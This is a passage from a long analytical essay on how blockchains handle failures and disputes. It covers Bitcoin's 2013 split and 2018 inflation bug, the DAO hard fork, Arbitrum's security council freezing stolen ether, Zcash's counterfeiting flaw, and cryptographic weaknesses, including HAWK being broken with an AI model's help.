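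The old chain caught up a few hours later. Miners on the abandoned chain lost 24 blocks, which carried 600 new coins in rewards at the time. One user spent $10,000 twice at the payment company OKPay, then explained publicly how it had happened.

Narayanan concludes that centralised decision-making resolved the split. Thousands of small miners might each have waited for somebody else to move first while the new chain drew further ahead. Buterin believed that Bitcoin would have carried on without intervention, and that users of the old version would only have had to upgrade. Narayanan's case is stronger, because many miners left their machines unattended and the split could have lasted for days. In that time, a thief could have copied the OKPay trick on a larger scale. But the intervention relied on the same concentration of computing power that makes a majority attack easier. It also relied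 on everyone wanting the same thing. Narayanan contrasts it with the long quarrel over block size, in which the developers had different goals and no agreed way to settle their differences.

### September 2018: half an explanation

In 2018 Bitcoin Core's developers had to fix a bug, CVE-2018-17144, without revealing how serious it was. To make the software faster, version 0.14 had dropped a slow check that a transaction doesn't use the same coin twice. A later check still detected the duplicate, but crashed the program. Version 0.15 then weakened that later check, so in most cases it confirmed only that the coin was on record, not that it was still unspent. A miner could have spent one coin twice in a single transaction, and nodes would have accepted the extra money. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly Details* (2018) notes that the bug had been in released versions for well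 over a year.

Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018) gives a timeline. At 14:57 UTC on 17 September, an anonymous reporter told developers of Core and of two rival programs that a miner could crash their nodes. At 17:47 Matt Corallo, a Core developer, realised that the same flaw could create coins. At 19:29 his colleague Greg Maxwell timestamped the hash of a test that demonstrated it. This commitment would let the developers prove later that they had known about the flaw, without revealing it yet.

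Corallo then gave the patch to the heads of Slush Pool, a mining pool, and told them only about the crash. The pool had upgraded by 20:48. The patch became public at 21:57, again described only as a fix for the crash. The developers published the rest of the details on 20 September, after someone had posted them on a forum. David Jaenson, a programmer, also worked them out independently that day. By then more than half of Bitcoin's computing power was running the fix.

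The secrecy was reasonable, since a full announcement on the first day would have shown every miner how to create money while most nodes were still vulnerable. Nobody exploited the bug on the main network, according to Bitcoin Optech's *CVE-2018-17144*. Somebody exploited it on the test network after the disclosure, and the nodes that had not upgraded got stuck and had to be repaired by hand. Still, for three days people installed an update without knowing its main purpose. They could read the patch, but few had the skill to see what Jaenson saw. They relied on a small group of developers to keep the secret and not to profit from it.

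Switching to Bitcoin Knots would not have helped, because it is a modified copy of Core and INCIBE's *CVE-2018-17144* (2018) lists it as vulnerable too. Miyaguchi and Buterin warn against this kind of false variety, such as 20 node programs that mostly use the same code. Programs written separately are less likely to have the same bug. But as the 2013 split showed, any small difference between two programs can divide the chain, and Narayanan thought it nearly infeasible to write a fully compatible alternative to Bitcoin's main software.

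### Should developers owe legal duties?

The American law professor Angela Walch has argued since 2016 that people with this much power should be *fiduciaries*, who, like trustees and company directors, are legally required to act loyally in someone else's interest. Walch argued that in emergencies such as the 2013 split, a few developers made decisions about other people's money that the owners could neither make nor judge. She also argued that calling the system decentralised hid this power and helped the developers avoid responsibility.

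Opponents reply that developers publish free code for strangers and can't make anyone run it. New Law Journal (2023) warned that developers could face billion-dollar claims from people they had never had contact with, which would strongly deter open-source work. Users also want incompatible things, so a developer who had to be loyal to everyone in the SegWit dispute would have failed somebody whatever the outcome.

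An English case almost tested the question. Craig Wright, a computer scientist who claimed to be Nakamoto, owned a Seychelles company called Tulip Trading. The company alleged that hackers had removed the keys to about £3 billion of cryptocurrency from his computer in February 2020. It sued 16 developers, including Wladimir van der Laan, one of the first people to hear of the 2018 bug. FF News reports that Tulip wanted them to write a software patch that would restore its control of the coins.

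The High Court stopped the claim in 2022. As Pardoe (2023) summarises the ruling, the judge, Falk, saw no realistic prospect of Tulip showing that the developers had breached any duty to it, and doubted that owners entrust their coins to a changing and unidentified group of programmers. A patch in Tulip's favour also risked harming third parties. Many people believe that one of the two addresses Tulip claimed holds coins stolen from Mt. Gox in 2011, so the patch might have given Tulip property that belonged to Mt. Gox's creditors.

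The Court of Appeal revived the claim in February 2023. Lord Justice Birss (2023), in *Tulip v Van der Laan and ors*, considered whether developers "may arguably" owe such duties, so the court decided only that the question deserved a trial. He also thought the duty might realistically include introducing code to move an owner's bitcoin to safety, in a passage quoted in Rosling King LLP's *Tulip Trading Ltd v Van Der Laan & Others* (2023). The judges treated decentralisation as a question of fact for trial rather than assuming it (The Barrister Group, *The Tulip Trading case and the future of liability in Web3*).

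The trial never took place, so English courts have still not settled the question. Wright dropped the Tulip claim after the High Court ruled in a separate case, in March 2024, that he was not Nakamoto. In its written judgment that May, the court found that he had also forged documents to support his story.

Tulip was a poor test of Walch's idea, because developers couldn't have recovered the coins alone. Miners and node operators could have refused the patch. The 2018 bug better shows the power developers really have, which is to know about a flaw before anyone else and choose what to tell people. A duty not to profit from such knowledge would cover that power and expose volunteers to much less risk than a duty to recover lost coins.

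### Core against Knots

Dashjr, who explained the way out of the 2013 split, now maintains Bitcoin Knots. In October 2025 Bitcoin Core raised the default limit on the extra data its nodes would pass along in one kind of output from 83 bytes to about 100,000. This didn't change which blocks were valid, and miners could already include such data. But critics thought Core's developers had ignored their users, and many switched to Knots, which kept a stricter limit.

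Some wanted to put limits into the rules themselves. Ohm (2025), in *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork*, proposed what became BIP-110, which would have made most large pieces of data invalid for a year. The main argument was that someone who stores a picture on the blockchain pays a fee to one miner, while every node operator has to download and store it. Ohm conceded that people could still split their data into small pieces, and that in theory a few users might lose money. The proposal required support from only 55 per cent of blocks, and *ReducedData Temporary Softfork (BIP-110/RDTS)* set a deadline of about 1 September 2026 for the rules to take effect even without that support.

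On 8 August, nodes that enforced BIP-110 began to reject every block that didn't signal support for it. In *BIP 110*, a post to the developers' mailing list the next day, Atack (2026) suggested marking the proposal as closed. Another developer, Murch, replied that just under 2.5 per cent of blocks had signalled support, and that the breakaway chain had grown by two blocks while the main chain had grown by 134. Greg Tonoski, a node operator, objected, citing an estimated 18,000 full nodes. Even if all of them were on his side, they could only reject blocks, because adding blocks takes miners.

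Dashjr later estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the computing power had stayed with the breakaway chain. At that rate, the next adjustment of the mining difficulty would have been about 25 years away. His side therefore changed the hash function through a hard fork, so Bitcoin's existing mining machines no longer work on its chain. Dashjr's *BLAKE2b Proof of Work (Consensus layer)* maintains that this chain is the real Bitcoin and calls the other one "Spamcoin". That is true only under the rules in his software, and nearly everybody else runs software with different rules.

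Much the same tactic had worked in 2017, when many businesses and miners already wanted SegWit, so a miner who held out risked producing coins that few people would buy. The 2026 attempt had less support, and nearly all the miners evidently expected buyers to stay with the main chain. Developers can offer people a new rule, but a minority that insists on it may end up with a separate currency. Ethereum's users split in a similar way in 2016 over a change that reversed a theft.

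### The walkaway test

The freedom to reject bad changes doesn't help much if nobody is left to write good ones. In March 2026 the Ethereum Foundation published a mandate that includes a "walkaway test", which Blockchain Commons summarises as whether Ethereum could keep working without the Foundation. A stricter version is whether Ethereum would survive if all its developers disappeared.

In June 2026 the Foundation parted with 54 people, roughly a fifth of its staff. Ethereum Foundation's *Organizational* attributes this to the mandate and a new financial policy. Cutting staff alone doesn't make Ethereum more independent if outside teams still need the Foundation's money. Miyaguchi and Buterin had written a year earlier that a hundred strong teams would not count as resilience if they all depended on the Foundation for funding. Blockchain Commons welcomed the mandate but objected that it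 sets a goal without a design for achieving it. It also doubted that the commitment would last, since the Foundation's executive leadership had changed twice in a year.

Ethereum would probably pass the easy form of the test. The network would keep running the day after the Foundation closed, because validators don't need its permission to add blocks. Repairing the software is harder than keeping it running. Bitcoin survived Nakamoto's departure because other people already understood the code and had earned users' confidence. In 2010, 2013 and 2018, Bitcoin needed someone who could diagnose a fault within hours and whom miners would believe. If all the experienced developers vanished, strangers could still read the public code and offer a patch, but most users couldn't tell a good patch from a malicious one.

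A network without developers would also be unable to replace today's signatures, which a powerful enough quantum computer could forge. Buterin wants Ethereum to replace these signatures before it reaches the point where its developers could safely leave.

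## What happens when the rules produce a result people reject?

When Bitcoin's software created 184 billion coins in 2010, nobody argued for keeping them. People disagree much more when a blockchain works properly and a program stored on it transfers one person's money to another.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In May 2016 it raised ether worth about $150 million, roughly 14 per cent of all ether in existence, from investors who would vote on which projects to back. An investor who disagreed with the others could split off and take a share of the ether to a new fund with the same rules.

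The contract sent a departing investor's ether before it reduced that investor's balance. On Ethereum, a payment can trigger a program belonging to the recipient, and on 17 June an attacker used one to request the same ether repeatedly. Suppose the attacker had a balance of 100. The contract sent 100 ether, and the attacker's program immediately requested another split. The contract still recorded a balance of 100, so it sent 100 more. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, a third of the fund. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a briefing from a law firm that worked on the Tulip case, says the ether taken was worth $50 million to $60 million at the time.

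Every node had run the contract correctly. The DAO's terms gave its code precedence over any description of it, so on paper the investors had accepted a program that allowed this. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, made that argument. Many people with no sympathy for the attacker also opposed a reversal, because it would make the record depend on what people thought was fair. New Public's *The Blockchain Con Men* quotes one user who asked what the technology was for if a third party could act "as judge and police". Some also suspected favouritism, since Buterin and other leading figures in Ethereum had served as the fund's curators.

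Supporters of a reversal answered that no investor had understood the terms as permission to take everybody else's money. Without a reversal, the thief would own more than 4 per cent of all ether, and Ethereum planned to move to proof of stake, which gives large holders more influence over the chain. The new fund's rules also locked up the stolen ether for about four weeks, so nobody had yet accepted any of it in good faith, and a reversal would take it only from the thief.

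Developers first proposed a soft fork to freeze the ether, but dropped the idea when researchers found that it would let attackers clog the network cheaply. The remaining option was a hard fork. To measure support, a website called Carbonvote asked holders to send an empty transaction to one of two addresses, and weighted each vote by the ether in the account. About 87 per cent of the weighted vote favoured the fork. But the votes represented only 4.5 million of roughly 82 million ether, a turnout of 5.5 per cent, and New Public reports that informal polls leaned the other way. The developers of Geth, the most popular node software, still used the Carbonvote result to set their program's default, so an operator who installed the new version and changed nothing supported the fork.

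On 20 July the new software moved the ether from The DAO and its offshoots to a contract that repaid the investors. The change erased no blocks. Most miners and businesses adopted it, while a minority kept the old rules under the name Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now had coins on both chains. On Ethereum Classic, the attacker kept the 3.6 million ether.

The best evidence that users accepted the reversal is that most of them stayed, although staying was also the easiest choice once the developers and exchanges had made their decisions. Ethereum Classic kept the original record, but that record wasn't permanent either, because attackers with a majority of the mining power rewrote parts of it in 2020.

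### The Parity wallets

Ethereum's users faced a similar question after November 2017 and gave the opposite answer. Hundreds of multisignature wallets made by the company Parity relied on one shared contract for the code that let them send money. Parity had left this contract without an owner. A user called devops199 claimed ownership and then triggered its self-destruct function, apparently by accident. This froze 587 wallets containing about 514,000 ether, worth some $150 million.

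In April 2018 a Parity employee proposed a hard fork to restore the shared contract. In a poll similar to Carbonvote, holders of about 55 per cent of the participating ether voted against the proposal, and holders of 39 per cent voted in favour. The developers never adopted it.

Parity's users had a better claim than The DAO's investors in one respect, because restoring the contract would have taken nothing from anybody. But other differences seem to have mattered more. The DAO had thousands of investors and held about a seventh of all ether, whereas the Parity wallets held about half a per cent. Some 60 per cent of the frozen ether belonged to a single project, Polkadot, led by Parity's co-founder Gavin Wood, so a rescue would have looked like a favour to the people whose code had failed. There was no deadline, because no thief was about to escape with the money. And people had already seen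 that a disputed fork could split the currency.

None of this amounts to a rule. Someone who lost ether to a faulty contract could not know in advance whether the rest of the Ethereum community would help, and that apparently depended a good deal on how many other people had lost money too.

### Arbitrum moves the thieves' ether

A hard fork needs the cooperation of thousands of node operators, but some newer networks let a small committee act for everyone. Arbitrum One is a *layer-2 network*, which processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and regularly posts the results there. Holders of its token, ARB, are collectively known as the Arbitrum DAO. They vote on changes to the network and elect a 12-member *security council*, which can change the network's core contracts immediately if nine members sign.

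On 18 April 2026, thieves used a forged report to rob KelpDAO's bridge, then moved some of the proceeds to an address on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's Security Council took 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from that address. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates this to 11:26 pm Eastern on 21 April. That must be a mistake for 20 April, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared just after midnight on the 21st.

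The council didn't have the thieves' private key, so it changed Arbitrum to accept an instruction in their name without their signature. Arbitrum receives instructions from Ethereum through a contract called the inbox, which normally identifies the actual sender of each one. The council installed a version that could name any address as the sender. It then sent an instruction that appeared to come from the thieves, moving their ether to an address that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could unlock, and restored the old inbox. All three steps took place in a single Ethereum transaction, so they would either all succeed or all fail.

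One of the council's members, Griff Green, had been The DAO's community organiser and helped to rescue part of its money in 2016. According to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026), Green said members had debated the technical, practical, ethical and political sides of the freeze for "countless hours". Nine of the 12 members voted for it, the minimum needed to carry it out.

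Most people who commented on Arbitrum's governance forum approved. One pointed out that everyone had known about the council, and another that the money would have disappeared during a full vote. Robby Greenfield also supported the decision but worried about the method. The council had shown that it could impersonate any address that uses Arbitrum's contracts on Ethereum, and nothing limited this power to recovering stolen money. Others wanted to know who may ask for a freeze, whether the authorities had asked for this one, and how soon a vote must follow.

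The council took ether from one address and left every other user alone, but the same nine signatures could have installed almost any code. Another commenter, who praised the council for having authority "within a narrow scope", confused what it did with what it could have done.

Greenfield contrasted the council's speed with that of Aave, a lending service whose token holders could not change its settings quickly enough to limit the damage from the same theft. The contrast is fair, but the council's freeze came more than two days after the theft. It worked because the thieves had not yet moved this ether.

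The dispute outside the forum was sharper. *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026) quotes the investor Haseeb Qureshi, who said in defense of the freeze that "decentralization is not a suicide pact". Michael Egorov, the founder of the exchange Curve, countered that a chain is not neutral if its council can freeze anyone's funds. Critics feared that a government could order the council to freeze a dissident's money next.

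A court had already made an order of that kind. Thieves stole about $320 million from a bridge called Wormhole in February 2022 and later put some of it into Oasis, a service run by smart contracts. According to Travers Smith, an English court ordered the company behind Oasis to use a flaw in the contracts to take the assets out without the thieves' key. The company had apparently never meant to have this power, but a court could order the company to use it once it existed. The order helped the victims of a theft, but a court could make a worse order in the same way.

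### Who owns the frozen ether?

In *Approve Release of Frozen ETH* (25 April 2026), Aave's developer, Aave Labs, joined KelpDAO, LayerZero and two other companies in asking the Arbitrum DAO to release the ether to a fund for the victims. On 1 May, with a US court's permission, a law firm served a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO" and posted the text in the proposal's forum thread. Anyone who moved the ether now risked contempt of court. The firm's clients had won terrorism judgments against North Korea totalling about $877 million before interest. They argued that if North Korean hackers had stolen the ether, it was North Korean property and could go towards the debt.

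A forum member replied that a thief doesn't own stolen goods, so the ether still belonged to the people who had lost it. They added that "code is law", if it meant anything here, favoured the victims, because the theft had violated the protocol's intended function. In the letter attributed to The DAO's attacker, the writer had used the same principle to argue that only the code counts, not intentions.

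The DAO's members went ahead with a preliminary vote. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports 182.2 million votes in favour, about 91 per cent, with nearly all the rest abstaining. Several delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders, worried that they could be personally liable and asked for the same legal protection as the council.

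On 8 May Judge Margaret Garnett of the federal court in Manhattan allowed the DAO to vote on sending the ether to Aave's American company, and shielded anyone who took part. But according to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, the restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer. The judge also left open whether the creditors could claim it. The Arbitrum Foundation then opened the binding vote. If it passed, Aave would hold the ether but could not pay the victims with it until the restraint ended.

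L2BEAT, a group that assesses layer-2 networks, voted in favour. Later in the thread, its governance team denied that the court had compelled the DAO to do this. That is true only in the sense that the DAO could have left the ether where it was. It couldn't do what the preliminary vote had approved, which was to send the ether straight to the victims' fund.

The public vote allowed outsiders to check the details of the transaction. A delegate known as cp0x noticed that it would move 0.05 ether less than the amount in the proposal. The difference, about $100, was set aside for the transaction fee. With the original freeze, only the small group that prepared it had been able to inspect the transaction before it took effect.

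### Freezes after the Binance theft

Companies froze far more money after the Binance theft of October 2026 than Arbitrum's council has ever frozen. According to Roberts, Tether, Circle and Coinbase froze about $2.5 billion of the stolen stablecoins. Binance's figure of $2.85 billion also covers other assets, and the company said it was subject to verification.

A stablecoin is a smart contract with a list of balances, and the main issuers wrote theirs to include a list of blocked addresses. Only the issuer's keys can add an address to that list. Once an address is listed, the contract blocks transfers of the tokens held there, and every node enforces this like any other rule. A thief whose address is listed still has a valid private key but can't use it to move those tokens. The issuer can also refuse to exchange them for dollars.

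The issuers could do this because they are trusted parties. People who hold USDT rely on Tether to back it and to avoid freezing their tokens without a good reason. A freeze can follow a government's mistake as well as a theft. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hide where coins came from, and Circle froze about $75,000 of its stablecoin at the listed addresses. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers.

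The thieves took about 18,270 bitcoins from Binance, by EconoTimes' count, and no company could block them on the chain because Bitcoin has no issuer. Roberts considered the stolen bitcoin and ether "gone for good". Binance has turned to the courts instead. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* reports that Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order in Abu Dhabi. According to Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions Frozen* (2026), court documents also require 18 companies, including Circle, to keep stolen tokens locked.

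*Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) describes how Binance has used Bitcoin transactions to send notices of court orders. Bitcoin's nodes will record such a notice but won't enforce it. The orders may still affect what people do, because an exchange that knows about them takes a legal risk if it accepts the coins.

Arbitrum's council acted again, freezing 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, which Brooks (2026) values at $30 million in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*. Getting the assets back takes much longer than freezing them. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) dates the freeze to 29 October, the day of the theft. Binance asked for the assets on 5 November, and voting was due to close on 4 December. If the vote passes, a further delay of at least 18 days means Binance can't receive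 anything before 22 December.

### Steem and borrowed votes

The stolen ARB tokens can also carry votes. The thieves took 74.6 million of them, almost half the 150 million votes in favour that the release needed. A thief who kept the tokens could have become one of the more powerful voters on Arbitrum, since a vote by token holders counts tokens no matter how their owner got them.

Something close to this happened in 2020 on Steem, a blockchain for social media. Token holders elected 20 leading "witnesses", who produced the blocks and decided on software changes. Steemit, the company that launched the network, had given itself a large share of the tokens and promised not to vote with them. In February Justin Sun, founder of the rival blockchain Tron, bought the company. The witnesses feared he would break the promise, so they changed the software to freeze the company's tokens.

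On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted for Sun's candidates with their customers' tokens. Within hours, those candidates had replaced all 20 witnesses and removed the freeze. Binance later withdrew its votes and said it had thought it was approving a routine upgrade. Sun's opponents left to start Hive, a copy of the network that excluded the company's tokens. In May, Steem's new witnesses confiscated about 23.6 million tokens from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to people who had opposed Sun.

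New Public sees the takeover as a betrayal of users' unspoken trust that large holders would not use their tokens to sway votes. The earlier witnesses also deserve criticism, because they had frozen tokens for fear of what their owner might do. Each side seized or froze the other's property when it had the votes, which is what critics of Arbitrum's council fear.

An attacker can win a vote with tokens held only briefly. In April 2022 someone borrowed about $1 billion of cryptocurrency to gain a two-thirds majority of the votes in Beanstalk, a stablecoin project. The borrower passed an emergency proposal that emptied the project's funds, then repaid the loan in the same transaction and kept about $77 million. Counting only tokens that voters had held since before the proposal would have stopped this.

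### Can discretion be narrow, slow and public?

Rules set in advance can limit the damage from some errors without anyone's judgement. A bridge that capped withdrawals at $10 million a day would have limited KelpDAO's $292 million loss to $10 million on the first day, although it would also have delayed some honest customers. But a cap can't identify the thief or return the money. And The DAO's programmers would have fixed their flaw if they had foreseen it. When rules fail in a way nobody predicted, someone has to decide that the result is an error and what to do about it. The claim that correcting errors requires discretion therefore seems right for unforeseen errors. The only alternative is to let the losses stand, as Ethereum did with Parity.

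Capozzalo and Russo want to limit the discretion of councils that can freeze coins. Networks with a council would publish in advance what would trigger a freeze, and token holders would have to approve each freeze within a fixed time or it would reverse automatically. Other networks could state that they have no such council, and users could choose between the two kinds. This would at least address the complaint, which Travers Smith also raises, that some of Arbitrum's users may not have known that the council could move their coins.

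The triggers are the weaker part of the proposal. One proposed trigger is a link to a sanctioned group, established by published standards for tracing coins. Yet when Aave challenged the creditors' claim to the ether, it argued that the link to North Korea was unproven. The council had relied on law enforcement to identify the thieves. Somebody would still have to judge such evidence, and Travers Smith warns that tracing can lead to an innocent person's address.

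A slow vote is useful for deciding who gets the money, but a freeze has to be fast, because thieves who see a week-long vote to freeze their coins will move them on the first day. So it makes sense to separate the two decisions, as Arbitrum partly did. Its council froze the ether quickly, and the token holders decided in public where it should go. The delay cost borrowers on Aave money, because their loans kept accruing interest while they waited.

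Arbitrum gave its council broad power. It could instead let the council do nothing except block an address for two weeks, but then the council couldn't repair faulty software. In May 2026 the Arbitrum Foundation told the council about a flaw in one of the contracts that control upgrades, and the council replaced the code less than three days later. Waiting for a vote would have left the known flaw open for several weeks.

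But a council that can change anything immediately is also a target for deception. On 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the KelpDAO theft, attackers stole about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. Travers Smith says they had posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences, and deposited more than $1 million of their own to seem genuine. They then got Drift's security council to sign transactions in advance that worked like a blank cheque. Approved changes at Drift took effect immediately, so the attackers could take control, list a worthless token as collateral, and withdraw real assets against it in twelve minutes.

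If there had been a delay of even a day, somebody might have noticed what the signatures allowed and cancelled them. The same delay would have given KelpDAO's thieves a day's notice to move their ether off Arbitrum. A network can reduce this conflict by delaying every power except a temporary freeze. Then attackers who fool the council could lock people's money for a while but not take it. Users would still depend on the council not to freeze the wrong person, and two weeks without access to savings can do real harm.

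## Have the proofs and the hardware themselves failed?

The thieves who robbed The DAO, Bybit, Drift, KelpDAO and Binance didn't have to break any cryptography. But cryptography is secure only if attackers can't solve the underlying mathematical problem, the proof system doesn't allow false proofs, and the software implements both correctly. Some systems also depend on a chip behaving as its manufacturer promises. All four assumptions have failed somewhere or come close to failing.

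### HAWK and the shortage of hard problems

Blockchains will eventually need signatures that quantum computers can't forge. In 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for more such schemes. One candidate was HAWK. Its designers included researchers at Leiden and at the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

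HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another. By July 2026 it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic then announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. Researchers had already proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would allow an attack, but they had not shown whether anyone could find one in this lattice.

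The attack roughly halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The versions intended for real use remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the designers withdrew it.

Nobody's money depended on HAWK, and NIST holds these competitions partly to find weak candidates before anyone uses them. An earlier candidate, SIKE, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. It is more worrying that the HAWK attack took only about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage fees, with guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack only combines well-known tools, so human experts could have found it. The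 same post argues that too few people have studied even the older problems, such as the one behind RSA encryption, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its model look impressive, but others can check the HAWK result by running the attack code it released, which recovers keys for a deliberately weakened version within hours. The model also produced a faster but still impractical attack on a reduced form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That result was much harder to check. The model worked on it for about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

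NIST can easily drop a weak candidate, but if a blockchain had already adopted it, someone would have to persuade every owner to move their coins to new keys before thieves worked out the old ones.

### The setup ceremony

Zcash is a currency that lets users hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment. They keep hidden coins in a *shielded pool*, and each payment includes a zero-knowledge proof that it creates no new money.

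Early versions of Zcash's software needed public parameters computed from a secret number. Anyone who knew the number could have forged proofs and created coins, so the developers held a *setup ceremony* to produce the parameters without anybody learning the number.

Suppose three people choose the secret numbers 5, 7 and 11. The ceremony starts from a public value g, in a system of arithmetic where it is easy to compute g^s from s but infeasible to recover s from g^s. The first person publishes g^5. The second raises this to the seventh power and publishes g^35, and the third raises that to the eleventh power to get g^385. All three then destroy their numbers. The combined secret is 385, but nobody has seen it. If the first two conspire, they know only that it is a multiple of 35. They could guess the third number in this example, but real secret numbers are far too large to guess.

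One honest participant is therefore enough, which is a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. But nobody can check afterwards whether any participant destroyed their number. As with a bridge's verifiers, having many participants adds little protection if they all run the same compromised software.

### A mistake in the paper

The flaw that Zcash's developers disclosed in 2019 didn't require any participant in the ceremony that generated the currency's parameters to cheat. Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind Zcash, found it on 1 March 2018 while preparing a conference talk. Hackett (2019) reports in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* that the mistake was in an influential paper on which Zcash and several other currencies had based their proofs. The paper's method for generating the parameters let a dishonest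 prover get around a consistency check. Anyone with the ceremony's transcript could have forged proofs, according to The Block's *Zcash Company discloses fixes to counterfeit vulnerability on the Zcash network* (2019), and the transcript had been public.

Only four people knew at first. They included a fix in an upgrade already planned for October 2018, which used a new ceremony. Meanwhile, the company told anyone who asked for the old transcript that it had been accidentally deleted, a cover story described in Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019). In November it privately warned two other affected currencies, but not Bitcoin Private, a smaller currency then worth $18 million. It told the public in February 2019. Zcash's developers had kept the bug secret for eleven months, compared with three days for Bitcoin Core's counterfeiting bug.

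When somebody created 184 billion bitcoins in 2010, anyone could see the amount. A forged Zcash payment would have had a proof that passed every node's check, and the proof system was designed to hide the amount. Rechecking old proofs would not have revealed the forgery, because the forged proof would have passed again.

Nodes can still count the coins that enter and leave a pool, since those amounts are public. Under a rule called the *turnstile*, they reject any withdrawal that would bring the total taken out above the total put in. A reply in the forum thread *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* explains the rule's limits by comparing the pool to a bucket. If 100 coins have gone in, nobody can take out 101, but a counterfeiter could create 50 and take those out without triggering the rule. The honest owners would discover the loss only when they tried to withdraw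 the last of their coins.

The company believed nobody had exploited the flaw, because few people understood the cryptography and it had seen no unusually large transfers. It conceded that it could not be certain. Both reasons are sensible, but they depend on judgments about how people probably behaved, and users of a verifiable currency weren't supposed to have to rely on such judgments.

### Proving false statements

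The flaw Gabizon found affected one method of building proofs. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a weakness in a technique that designers use much more widely.

Many proof systems start out as a conversation in which the prover commits to a whole computation, the verifier picks random places to inspect, and the prover reveals what is there. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares this to a teacher who marks 10 answers out of 100. If 20 answers are wrong, the teacher has roughly a 10 per cent chance of missing them all. Real systems arrange the computation so that inspection is far more likely to reveal an error.

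A prover can't interact separately with every node on a blockchain. A method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986 avoids the need to, by using a hash of the prover's commitment to choose which places to inspect. Anyone can compute the hash later and confirm that the right places were inspected. But a dishonest prover can now alter a wrong answer slightly and hash everything again until it escapes detection. With about a one in ten chance per attempt, this would take only about ten attempts on average, so a real system has to make that chance extremely small.

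In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that the technique is secure if the hash function produces truly random results. No real hash function does, because it is a fixed program that the prover can run too. In the early 2000s researchers built protocols that failed for this reason, but because they had designed the protocols to fail, most programmers concluded that practical systems were safe.

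Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a practical proof system in which a hash function selects which steps of a program to check. They wrote a program that could work out which of its own steps the hash would select and make those steps pass. They could also hide it inside another program without changing that program's answers. Someone could then produce an accepted proof that the combined program had given an answer it never gave. The attack works whichever hash function the designers choose.

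The research began when the Ethereum Foundation asked Rothblum to review the announcement of a planned prize for attacks on such proofs. He was startled to learn that the foundation's cryptographers didn't know about the earlier failures. This mattered because some of the networks that process transactions for Ethereum rely on these proofs.

Polyhedra, which offered the affected system, quickly released a patch based on the researchers' suggestion. The patch requires the program under inspection to be simpler than the hash function, so that the program can't contain a copy of the hash function and predict the result. Some applications may not be able to accept that restriction, and Rothblum warned that blocking this attack doesn't rule out others. Fenzi has since studied the same weakness for computations written in another common format in *How to prove more false statements* (2026).

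Experts disagree about how dangerous the attack is. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University was more worried about ordinary programming errors, since nobody would have a good reason to choose a program with the trap inside. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the attack exciting in theory but highly contrived. Eylon Yogev of Bar-Ilan University thought thieves could easily adapt it to steal money, and Ran Canetti of Boston University pointed out that an attacker might slip the trap into complicated code during a routine modification.

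The attack is hard to use against a short, fixed program that many people have read. It is more plausible when a company supplies a long program and regularly updates it. Tests would not reveal the trap, because the program gives the right answer every time.

### A missing equation

Thaler's worry about programming errors turned out to be justified in 2026. A zero-knowledge proof typically shows that some hidden numbers satisfy a list of equations, known as a *circuit*. If the programmers leave an equation out, people can still make and check proofs, but the proofs establish less than people think.

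An exchange's proof of reserves is a simple example. It needs an equation that forces every binary digit of a balance to be 0 or 1. Without that equation, the exchange could enter −10 as the last digit and 0 for all the others. This would give an invented customer a balance of −10, which the exchange could again use to hide its debts.

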